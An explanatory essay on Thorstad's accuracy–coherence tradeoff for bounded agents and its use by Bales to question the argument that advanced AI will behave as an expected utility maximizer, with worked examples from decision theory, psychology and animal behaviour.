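# The accuracy–coherence tradeoff and the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

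## Coherence, accuracy and the argument about advanced AI

A common prediction in AI safety is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers. An expected utility maximizer chooses as if it assigned a number (a utility) to every possible outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, added up the results for each option, and took the option with the highest total. The usual argument for the prediction relies on coherence, which roughly means that an agent's beliefs and preferences fit together. An incoherent agent can lose money, or whatever else it cares about, to anyone who notices the incoherence. Capable systems presumably avoid needless losses, so AI should become coherent as developers make it more capable, and an agent with fully coherent preferences is an expected utility maximizer.

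One objection is that the pressure to make AI capable need not make it coherent, because an agent with limited time, memory and computation may do better with methods that make it less coherent. The claim about limited agents comes from Thorstad's *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (accepted in 2021, published in 2024), a philosophy paper that doesn't discuss AI. Bales used the claim in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) to challenge the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

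### Coherence

Coherence here is the fitting together of an agent's attitudes by formal rules, and the rules differ with the kind of attitude.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone fairly confident of rain tomorrow might have credence 0.8 in it. Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms: no credence is below 0, a logical truth gets credence 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. So credences in heads and not-heads must add up to 1. Plain beliefs, which a person either has or lacks, are coherent when they are consistent, meaning they could all be true together. Preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee also shouldn't strictly prefer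 coffee to tea.

Among other things, philosophers disagree about which patterns count as incoherent and whether to assess an agent's preferences, its choices or its dispositions to choose. Thorstad mostly avoids these disputes by relying on requirements that nearly everyone accepts.

An agent can follow all of these rules and still be badly wrong about the world. Someone with credence 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.01 that it will land tails is coherent but will lose a lot of bets.

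One traditional reason to care about coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent by its own credences, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. A bookie sells one ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails. The standard way of tying credences to bets assumes that an agent will pay its credence times the prize, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* illustrates this with a similar case. The agent therefore pays 60 cents for the heads ticket and 70 cents for the tails ticket, $1.30 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 30 cents however the coin lands.

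To do this, the bookie only needs to know the agent's credences and needs no inside knowledge of the coin. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookie would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1. If an agent will either buy or sell the two tickets at prices p and q, a bookie can take |p + q − 1| dollars from it for certain, so the agent avoids a sure loss only if the prices sum to 1.

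The example of the coin with a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017). The agent trades one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because it values that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. Yudkowsky grants that the betting set-up is artificial. Sensible people don't offer to buy and sell bets at a single price, if only because someone who is keen to trade may know something they don't. He uses the bets as shorthand for a longer story in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer.

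Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Dutch books don't constrain preferences. The corresponding device for preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent by its own preferences but together leave it with what it started with and less money.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is closeness of judgments to the truth. A yes-or-no judgment is simply right or wrong, but a credence of 0.7 in something true is only partly right, and grading it takes a scoring rule. The Brier score is a standard one. Write c(X) for the agent's credence in a proposition X, and v(X) for the truth value of X, which is 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. The Brier score is the sum of the squared distances between the two:

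B = Σ (c(X) − v(X))²

The sum runs over every proposition in which the agent has a credence. The score measures inaccuracy, so lower is better, and a score of zero means credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Philosophers have proposed other scoring rules and argue over what could justify picking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* covers this debate. The practical counterpart of accuracy is decision quality, or how good an agent's chosen options are for that agent.

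Measuring the accuracy of credences with a Brier score requires knowing what is true, but checking their coherence does not. Accuracy dominance theorems nevertheless connect the two by showing that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out. Thorstad accepts these theorems. His claim is about the methods agents use to form their credences.

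### Bounded agents and the accuracy–effort tradeoff

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computation, unlike an unbounded or ideal agent. Every person and every computer is bounded. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted a theory of rational behavior for creatures with the information and computing power they actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* includes his example of chess. Perfect play by the minimax algorithm, which works backwards from the possible ends of the game, would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

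Coherence can be just as hard to achieve. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics, so a perfectly coherent bettor would already be certain of it. A real bettor would have to compute it, which might cost more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and some were even laudable.

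A bounded agent can't do everything, so it has to settle on cognitive strategies, which are procedures for forming judgments or making decisions. The strategies that give the most accurate judgments or the best decisions tend to be among the most laborious. This is the accuracy–effort tradeoff, for which Thorstad cites 1985 work by the psychologists Eric Johnson and John Payne. For example, a shopper who wants to know what a full trolley will cost can add up the exact prices, or can round each one to the nearest pound first, which is quicker but usually a little off. It would be strange to call the shopper who rounds irrational. *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad's short summary of the longer paper, draws the usual conclusion that accuracy can't be the only thing that makes a way of thinking rational, because people have other uses for the effort.

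Thorstad models the accuracy–coherence tradeoff on the accuracy–effort tradeoff. An accuracy–coherence tradeoff exists when the strategies with higher expected accuracy or decision quality have lower expected coherence. A shopper who rounds prices may get the exact total by luck, but this is not evidence against the accuracy–effort tradeoff, which concerns how methods perform on average. Similarly, one judgment that is both accurate and coherent is not evidence against the accuracy–coherence tradeoff.

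Thorstad doesn't claim that the accuracy–coherence tradeoff always occurs. The accuracy–effort tradeoff doesn't always occur either. On small data sets, counting the cues for and against a prediction is often more accurate than linear regression, which takes more effort because it fits a weight to each cue. A few cases where the more coherent method is also the more accurate would therefore not refute Thorstad's thesis. But the thesis alone doesn't settle any particular case. That requires knowing the conditions that produce the tradeoff, and Thorstad treats finding them as the main task.

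Thorstad argues that among the methods a bounded agent can use, the more coherent ones are often less accurate, so an agent might become more coherent with no extra effort and be worse off for it. This is a stronger claim than the familiar, and true, point that coherence takes effort and bounded agents fall short of it. The psychologist Amos Tversky came close to Thorstad's claim in 1969, when he remarked that a method that violates transitivity may prove superior once one allows for the difficulty of comparing options and for errors of judgment.

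### The coherence argument

Bales states the argument in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems at least roughly comparable to humans in cognitive ability. He credits it to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who hinted at it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk who developed it from 2015. Bales deliberately keeps his version simple and notes that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced.

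Expected value is easiest to see with money. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility theory has the same structure, with utilities in place of pounds and the agent's credences in place of known chances:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an act, s ranges over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of doing a in s. Bales wants to predict behavior, so he considers the claim that AGI will choose as if it calculated this sum, which is weaker than the claim that it does so internally. Similarly, he takes preferring A to B to mean being disposed to choose A over B.

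A representation theorem connects preferences to the expected utility formula. It concerns prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For instance, leaving the umbrella at home might be a prospect with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. The theorem assumes four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds a pair it cannot compare.
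- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough, and will hold on to B if the chance of C is large enough. Nothing is so bad that the agent refuses to run even the tiniest risk of it.
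- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability to one that yields B with the same probability, provided both gambles yield the same thing otherwise.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Thornley stresses the converse, that no such function exists for an agent that violates even one axiom. Both results are mathematical and undisputed. But they leave open what the agent wants (a saint and a miser can both satisfy the axioms), and they give no reason to think that any real agent satisfies the axioms. Bales needs premises about exploitation to supply that reason.

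Bales calls one of the premises Exploitability. It says that anyone who violates an axiom is open to a money pump, a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The fullest attempt to show this is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality. Under that requirement there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, though Thornley disputes the one for completeness where the agent is an AI. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. In Bales's illustration, an agent that violates continuity pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and would pay the same penny however small the risk. That is peculiar, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, so Bales concludes that Exploitability is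 false or at least unsupported. He thinks the argument can survive if it is modified, for example by keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption.

Informativeness is the premise that knowing AGI will act as a maximizer helps us predict what it will do. Without this premise, the argument's conclusion could be true but useless for prediction. The premise fails as it stands, because any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns positive utility to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else. Bales argues that getting predictions from the theory requires further claims about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have.

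The remaining premise, Avoidance, is that AGI will not be exploitable in this way. The case for it is that a great deal of effort goes into making AI systems capable. People work on them directly, developers and markets keep the stronger systems and drop the weaker ones, and AI can help to build better AI. If exploitable preferences make systems less competent, this effort should tend to remove them.

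Thorstad's tradeoff bears on that last step. Developers and markets reward good answers and good decisions, not agreement with four axioms. If the methods that gave the best results were always the most coherent, rewarding results would also produce coherence. If Thorstad is right, they often aren't, and the same pressure could favor less coherent systems. Bales cites him for a version of this point, among other reasons for doubting Avoidance. How much it weakens the premise depends on whether Thorstad's examples hold up and whether a system with far more computation than any human would still face the tradeoff.

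## How less coherent methods can give better answers

Thorstad makes his case for the accuracy–coherence tradeoff mostly through worked examples. He uses one name for the tradeoff in judgments and in decisions because it occurs in similar cases and for similar reasons. Most of his examples start as decisions, which he then rewrites as judgments. He gives no estimate of how often the tradeoff occurs.

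### The car buyer

Suppose someone buying a car cares most about having an automatic transmission, then about price, then about safety. She could use lexicographic choice, comparing the cars on the most important feature, then comparing any that tie for best on the next feature, and so on until one remains. Thorstad calls this "quite a silly way to buy a car". Many cars are automatic and few cost exactly the same, so she will nearly always end up with the cheapest automatic on the lot, however dangerous it is.

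Semilexicographic choice improves on it by ignoring small differences. Say the buyer ignores price gaps under $1,000 and safety gaps of up to one star. She is looking at three automatics: car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has 2.5 stars, and car C costs $17,800 and has one star.

- A against B: the price gap is $400, which she ignores. A is 1.5 stars safer, so she picks A.
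- B against C: the price gap is $800, which she also ignores. B is 1.5 stars safer, so she picks B.
- C against A: the price gap is $1,200, which is too big to ignore. She picks C on price and never looks at its single star.

So she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lexicographic choice can't produce a cycle like this. It ranks these cars by price alone, with C first, B second and A last. The semilexicographic buyer's choice between A and B also depends on whether C is on offer. When all three cars are available, she rules out A because it costs over $1,000 more than C, then rules out C because B is much safer, and buys B. If C were not available, she would buy A.

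Whether she is better off than the lexicographic buyer depends on how much she values safety. If she would pay $600 for each extra star, A is the best car for her and C the worst, so the semilexicographic rule gets two of the three pairs right and the lexicographic rule gets none. If a star is worth only $200 to her, the order reverses, and the lexicographic rule gets all three pairs right while the semilexicographic rule gets one. Thorstad relies on the common view that semilexicographic choice improves decisions. That seems fair for most people buying cars, but the rule itself doesn't guarantee better decisions.

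The $600 buyer shows how incoherent choices can be better than coherent ones. The cars have a true order for her, so choices that form a cycle must include at least one mistake. Transitive choices might include none, but they might also include three, which is worse than a cycle with only one.

The semilexicographic rule comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which describes an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer treats scores within three points of each other as equal and takes the more experienced applicant. This is a reasonable way to deal with a noisy measurement, but it leads to cycles for the same reason as the car buyer's rule.

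Tversky also ran experiments to find people who choose this way. In one, students were shown two gambles at a time from a set of five and chose one. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4, with each 25-cent drop in the prize raising the chance of winning by 1/24. The students saw the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Eight of 18 students showed signs of the predicted pattern in a first session, and those eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. They tended to take the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbors and the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

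Early replications supported Tversky, but Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that more recent research has cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Thorstad's argument can still hold, because it depends on the rule being a good one that sometimes produces cycles, not on many people using it. Tversky also designed the gambles to expose the rule's flaws, and thought that such shortcuts could work very well when nobody has arranged the choices to exploit them.

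### Judging which city is larger

The same thing can happen with judgments about facts. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. A shortcut called "take the best" ranks cues, such as whether a city has an airport or is a national capital, by how reliably each one points to the larger city. The judge goes down the list until one city does better on a cue, and names that city. This is lexicographic choice applied to judgments, and it has the same weakness, because a city that leads on the top cue wins however badly it does on the others.

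Thorstad considers a more cautious method, "take the n-best". The judge keeps a running count of how many cues favor each city and stops when one city is n cues ahead. Take the best is the version in which n is 1. His example of "take the 2-best" has three cities and five cues, with the most reliable cue first and higher numbers pointing to a larger city:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
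| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- A against B: the cities tie on cue 1, and cue 2 puts B one ahead. Cue 3 levels the count, and cues 4 and 5 put A two ahead. The judge says that A is larger.
- B against C: cue 1 puts C one ahead and cue 2 levels the count. Cues 3 and 4 put B two ahead, so the judge says that B is larger.
- C against A: cues 1 and 2 both favor C. The judge stops there and says that C is larger, without reaching the three cues that favor A.

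These judgments form a cycle. Nearly everyone also believes that "larger than" is transitive, and that belief is inconsistent with the three judgments taken together.

The take-the-best method produces no cycle on this table, ranking C first, then B, then A. A judge who waits for a lead of three cues, and picks whichever city is ahead if the cues run out, also avoids a cycle, ranking A first, then B, then C. Only the method between these two is incoherent here, so a more thorough method isn't always less coherent. Thorstad adds that similar examples exist for larger values of n.

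The table doesn't include the cities' populations, so we can't use it to determine which method is most accurate. Thorstad has an indirect reason for expecting take the n-best to be more accurate than take the best. As n grows, the method turns into simple cue counting, which often performs about as well as linear regression. But that is evidence about large n, and the cycle arises when n is 2. Thorstad also acknowledges that take the best is already fairly accurate in many settings, and he hasn't measured how much the extra caution improves accuracy.

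### Strategic variety

A single rule produced each of those cycles. An agent can also contradict itself by using several rules that disagree, and Thorstad thinks the risk grows with the number of rules. Psychologists who study heuristics often recommend having many such rules, because none works well everywhere. Each added rule makes the agent more likely to have one that suits the problem, but also more likely to use different rules on two similar problems and get conflicting answers.

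Thorstad gives the example of a shopper who chooses between two cereals, Mighty Muesli and Good Granola, every week. On the first trip she thinks hard, counts the good points of each, and buys the muesli. After that she buys it by default. Over the following months its makers shrink the box and raise the price. She notices but keeps buying it until she reconsiders, perhaps after a set number of trips. She then thinks hard again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before.

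Choosing muesli one week and granola the next might only mean that she is indifferent. Thorstad rules this out by supposing that granola was ten cents off in the last week she chose muesli. She therefore liked muesli at least as much as discounted granola, which she surely prefers to full-price granola. If her preferences are transitive, she strictly prefers full-price muesli to full-price granola. If muesli was discounted the following week, when she chose granola, the same reasoning shows that she strictly prefers full-price granola to full-price muesli. Her preferences are incoherent if she strictly prefers each cereal to the other.

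Another shopper makes a new decision every week, so she needs a quick rule to keep the total effort down. She uses lexicographic choice, with quality as the top feature. Because Mighty Muesli is still the higher-quality cereal, she keeps buying it as the box shrinks and the price rises, and she ends up with the worse deal even though she never reverses a preference.

The result depends on the details Thorstad picks. A lexicographic shopper who put price first would have dropped the muesli as soon as it became the more expensive box. Establishing the general claim would require tracking the judgments and decisions that agents with larger and smaller toolboxes make over a lifetime, and scoring them for accuracy and coherence. Thorstad admits that this may be impossible in practice and that the answer could depend on the choice of measure.

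One could object that the shopper simply changed her preferences, as anyone is free to do. Thorstad replies that the usual reasons for a change are missing. She hasn't acquired a taste for granola, had a transformative experience, or learned anything new about either cereal since the previous week. An objector could insist that the date itself is new evidence, but the shopper would probably deny that it affects which cereal is better.

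This reply leaves another objection open. Someone who grabs the usual box out of habit may not be expressing any preference between this week's boxes, so she would have no earlier preference to contradict. The objection fails if preferring something just means being disposed to choose it, as Bales assumes, but even then her disposition changed from one week to the next. The car buyer is a better case for Thorstad because she has all three of her dispositions at the same time. Tversky pointed out that without repeated choices, one can always attribute a cycle to a change of taste, and his students made each choice 20 times.

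Thorstad turns the cereal case into one about judgment by having the shopper buy for her Aunt Edna. The shopper works out carefully what Edna would like, relies on her memory of the answer for a while, and then works it out again. One week she judges that Edna prefers the muesli and the next that Edna prefers the granola, while also believing that Edna's tastes haven't changed. A shopper who uses the take-the-best heuristic every week avoids this inconsistency but keeps wrongly believing that Edna wants the small, expensive box. I think this is the weakest of the examples.

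A person who corrects a mistake normally gives up the old judgment, so it conflicts with the new one only if we count both as judgments the person holds.

None of these examples involves credences that break the probability axioms. A forecaster might break them by using one rule to estimate a 0.6 chance of rain and another to estimate a 0.5 chance of a dry day, since the two chances add up to more than 1. But Thorstad doesn't work through a case like this, or show that such a forecaster would be more accurate than a coherent one.

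### Cognitive complexity

The other cause Thorstad identifies is cognitive complexity. An agent that can process a lot of information in elaborate ways can't do so every time. It has to be selective, so it can end up treating the same object differently on different occasions.

The car buyer is selective about information. She checks safety only when two prices are close, which is usually a good sign that price alone shouldn't settle the choice, so she compares safety ratings for A and B and for B and C, but not for C and A. The cereal shopper, who is selective about effort, could make herself coherent by never thinking about cereal again and always buying muesli, but she would then be permanently stuck with a bad choice.

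Thorstad argues that bounded agents often can't consult all the information every time, and he sees no quick fix that would reduce incoherence without a good deal of extra effort or lost accuracy. This argument is more convincing for choices with many features than for three cars with two features, where there is a quick fix. The buyer can decide how many dollars a star is worth, give each car a total score, and compare the scores, which will never produce a cycle. Tversky explained why scoring takes more work than comparing options feature by feature. Scoring two options separately on n features takes 2n judgments about how much one feature matters relative to the others, while comparing them feature by feature takes only n of those judgments, plus n easy comparisons of the two options on the same feature.

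Using all the information isn't enough for coherence anyway. Tversky studied agents who take the difference between two options on each feature, convert it into an advantage or disadvantage, and add up the results. Such an agent likes x at least as much as y when

Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) ≥ 0

where uᵢ(x) is the value of x on feature i and the function φᵢ turns a difference on that feature into an advantage. Tversky proved that with three or more features, these preferences are sure to be transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling a difference always doubles its weight.

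Suppose a tenant is comparing three flats whose scores for size, light and quiet are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), and counts a two-point lead as four times as important as a one-point lead. The first flat trails the second by one point on size and one on light but leads by two on quiet, so it wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. By the same arithmetic, the second flat beats the third and the third beats the first. The tenant's preferences are therefore cyclic, even though each comparison used every score.

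Thorstad later wrote a separate paper on complexity, *The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, which Arvan (2025) listed on the website New Work in Philosophy as forthcoming in the journal *Mind*. A tradeoff between complexity and coherence supports the original thesis only if complexity also tends to improve accuracy. Thorstad argued in 2021 that it does, because complex methods can respond to more of what matters in a problem, and because complex minds seem to have evolved to cope with complex environments.

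### Humans and other animals

If complexity leads to incoherence, simple creatures should be more coherent than complicated ones, and Thorstad believes they are. Psychologists have found humans violating nearly every axiom of logic, probability theory and decision theory, whereas "an incoherent rat is a noteworthy scientific finding". Thorstad's explanation comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who argues that simpler minds can satisfy the axioms of rational choice more easily.

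Some of the evidence for this contrast is weak. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, while humans tend to turn down low offers as unfair. But a person who cares about fairness can have coherent preferences and still turn down a low offer. Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees do no better than humans, since researchers have found inconsistent preferences in animals too.

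Even an animal as simple as the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can have cyclic preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put worms in the middle of a dish with a different attractive chemical on each side and counted where they went. For one set of three odors, the worms reliably preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. This happened because one odor in the background could make another repellent, but not the other way round. The worms' preferences were mostly transitive, and only 3% of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the experimenters could classify with confidence produced full cycles.

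Comparing species is also hard because experimenters can describe the options to a human but have to let an animal experience them. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that this experience can change the animal's bodily state, so some apparent irrationality may come from the experiment. Animals would then be more coherent than they look, which would support Thorstad's argument. On the other hand, psychologists have spent decades looking for incoherence in humans and have hardly looked for it in plants, so the lack of known cases in plants is weak evidence that plants are coherent.

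Slime molds have no neurons, and their preferences between foods can change when an experimenter adds another option. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, traced this to positive feedback. The more of a slime mold has committed to a food source, the faster the rest follows. In their model, the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so feedback that suits a choice between two foods doesn't suit a choice among three. Some ant colonies have weaker feedback and more stable preferences.

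Nicolis and colleagues scored simulated group decisions by how often the best option won and how much of the group committed to it. Strong feedback, which makes preferences shift with the number of options, scored better than weak feedback. This result counts against the idea that simple creatures are coherent, but it is some of the best support for Thorstad's main thesis.

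## Why the theorems linking accuracy to coherence leave room for a tradeoff

Thorstad's examples suggest that an agent can lose accuracy by becoming more coherent. For credences, some well-known theorems seem to rule this out. Take the agent from the Dutch book, who has credence 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails. The nearest pair of credences that adds up to 1 is 0.45 and 0.55, and it has a lower (better) Brier score however the coin lands:

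| Credences in heads and tails | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The coherent pair dominates the incoherent one because it is more accurate in every case. As Babic recounts in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, the philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 that, given suitable ways of measuring accuracy, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that dominates it.

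A graph with the credence in heads on one axis and the credence in tails on the other shows why. The coherent pairs form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is always at one end. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the truth. Moving from (0.6, 0.7) to the nearest point on the line brings the agent closer to both ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, both squared distances fall by the square of the length of the move, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

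Bounded agents can rarely reach full coherence, so some philosophers have asked whether it helps to get closer. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, measure incoherence as the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent set, and show that certain ways of reducing it always improve accuracy. They developed this work in 2018, and Staffel extended it in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020). According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel's book shows that some move toward coherence also reduces how much a bookie can take from the agent, though Konek thinks her overall argument needs a small change.

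*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* includes two theorems from this work, which hold for the Brier score and a range of other measures. Below, I(c, w) denotes the inaccuracy of credences c in possible world w, D(c) denotes their degree of incoherence, and c* denotes the coherent credences nearest to c.

- Linear Improvement: if c is incoherent, then for every λ between 0 and 1, the credences λc + (1 − λ)c* strictly dominate c. In other words, moving any part of the way straight toward the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy for certain.
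- Dominance-to-Coherence: if I(c, w) < I(c′, w) in every world w, then D(c) < D(c′). If c is at least as accurate as c′ in every world and more accurate in some, then D(c) ≤ D(c′). So credences that dominate others are never the more incoherent of the two.

For example, moving the agent halfway, to credences of 0.525 and 0.625, lowers its Brier score to about 0.616 if the coin lands heads and 0.416 if it lands tails. Giacomo Molinari has since shown that the degree of incoherence, suitably measured, equals the guaranteed accuracy an agent is missing out on, which is 0.045 in the coin example.

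These results allow one agent to be more coherent than another but less accurate, since coherent credences can be badly wrong. Even so, Thorstad thinks that, given the theorems, it would be odd if accurate credences tended to be incoherent, so he has to explain how there could be a tradeoff.

Babic argues that rankings of agents by their degree of incoherence depend too much on luck. In his example, two incoherent agents toss a coin once and update their credences about its bias by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The agent who started closer to coherence can end up further from it than the other if the coin lands tails, but stay closer if it lands heads, and neither agent controls how it lands.

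### Methods and their results

Thorstad's explanation relies on Herbert Simon's 1976 distinction between theories of substantive rationality, which assess the results of deliberation, such as credences and preferences, and theories of procedural rationality, which assess the deliberation itself. Both theorems compare finished sets of credences, but an agent that wants more coherent credences has to change the methods that produce them. Thorstad argues that, past a certain point, those changes make the credences less accurate.

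The theorems guarantee that a better set of credences exists, but not that the agent has a practical way to find it. A more coherent method can also lead to coherent credences that are far from the ones nearest the agent's original credences. An agent that gave every coin credence 1 in heads and 0 in tails would be coherent with almost no effort. On a fair coin, its average Brier score would be 1, which is worse than the 0.55 for the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.7.

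In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) uses an argument from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski as a further reason to look at methods. Many theories require an agent to believe whatever its current evidence supports, which leaves no time to think about new evidence. To work out how much delay is reasonable, we have to ask first how the agent should deliberate and then how long that takes.

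Simon held that behavior is procedurally rational when "it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". If the same is true of beliefs, an incoherent belief can be rational because a good method produced it. In the 2023 paper, Thorstad adopts a weaker view, on which methods and beliefs need to be assessed separately. A critic can still call the belief irrational on this view, but would be leaving out that the agent could have avoided it only by using a worse method.

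The theorems also cover only credences, not preferences or yes-or-no judgments. No consistent ranking is certain to do better than the judge whose answers about three cities formed a cycle because, as with the cars, a cycle always gets at least one pair right, while a ranking can get all three wrong. So the theorems don't undermine the city example, but they do pose a problem for the claim that the tradeoff extends to credences, for which Thorstad gives no worked case.

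### A tradeoff between credences

The following case is an illustration made up to fill that gap, and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that 20% of the buses on a route are early, 30% are late and 50% are on time, so 50% are off schedule one way or the other. A commuter who doesn't know these figures has watched 10 buses. She wants to estimate the chances that the next bus will be early, that it will be late, and that it will be off schedule. She could use any of three methods:

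- Raw frequencies: she counts the buses of the relevant kind, k, and divides by 10. Her estimates are coherent, because the early buses and the late buses add up to the off-schedule buses.
- Separate estimates: for each question, she adds one imaginary bus for "yes" and one for "no", which gives (k + 1)/12. This protects her from extreme conclusions based on a small sample. But her estimates for early and late include an imaginary bus each, while her estimate for off schedule includes only one. The estimates for early and late therefore always add up to 1/12 more than the estimate for off schedule.
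- Joint estimates: she adds one imaginary bus to each of the three categories (early, late and on time). This gives (k + 1)/13 for early and for late, and she adds those two together for off schedule. These estimates are coherent.

The table gives her estimates for a sample of no early buses, three late ones and seven on time. The last column gives each method's expected error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the true chance, averaged over all the samples she might have seen and summed over the three questions.

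| Method | Early | Late | Off schedule | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.062 |
| Separate estimates | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.047 |
| Joint estimates | 0.077 | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.039 |

For an event with true chance p, the expected error of the raw frequency is p(1 − p)/10. The expected error of (k + 1)/12 is

(10p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²) / 144

The term 10p(1 − p) comes from chance variation in the sample, which matters less now that she divides by 12. The term (1 − 2p)² comes from pulling every estimate toward one half. Scoring her credences against what the next bus does would add 0.62 to every method's expected error, so the ranking would stay the same.

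If the commuter can only choose between raw frequencies and separate estimates, she faces an accuracy–coherence tradeoff, because separate estimates cut her expected error by a quarter but are always incoherent. The gain in accuracy depends on the true chances. With 10 observations, (k + 1)/12 has a lower expected error than the raw frequency only for chances between about 14% and 86%. Outside that range, the pull toward one half increases the expected error.

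Joint estimates remove the tradeoff, since they are coherent and the most accurate. But to use them she has to know that early, late and on time are the only possibilities, and that "off schedule" combines two of them. That is easy with buses but much harder for an agent that gets its questions one at a time, over months, and can't tell which are related.

People seem to estimate probabilities in much the same way as the commuter who treats each question separately. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that a person judging a probability calls to mind N examples, from memory or imagination, counts the number S that fit, and arrives at

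(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the number of imaginary examples added on each side. With β = 1 and N = 10, this is the commuter's formula. Their own example is a fairground game of throwing balls at coconuts. Someone who remembers a single throw, which hit a coconut and knocked it off its stick, would put the chance of a hit at 2/3. By the same formula, the chance of a hit that knocks the coconut off is 2/3 and the chance of a hit that doesn't is 1/3. Those two should add up to the chance of a hit, but they add up to 1. Even so, this person is being more sensible than someone who concludes from one throw that every throw will hit. Zhu and colleagues explicitly describe their model as giving up coherence for accuracy.

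When someone splits an event into two parts, the model predicts that their estimates for the parts will add up to more than their estimate for the whole, by β/(N + 2β) on average. Costello, Watts and colleagues had already found errors in this direction. They explained them by proposing that people misremember some of their examples, which also pulls estimates toward one half. On that account, the incoherence comes from bad memory and not from using a more accurate method. The two models make the same average predictions for single events and simple combinations, so these errors can't show which is right. They differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In two experiments on the weather, Zhu and colleagues found that their model best described 40 of 59 participants in one and 52 of 84 in the other. This is only moderate support for the idea that people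 trade coherence for accuracy, because the memory model did better for most of the other participants.

Zhu and colleagues assume that people call up new examples for every question, while the commuter in the bus example uses the same 10 buses throughout. With new examples each time, even raw frequencies rarely add up exactly, though they do on average, so people have less coherence to lose than the commuter does.

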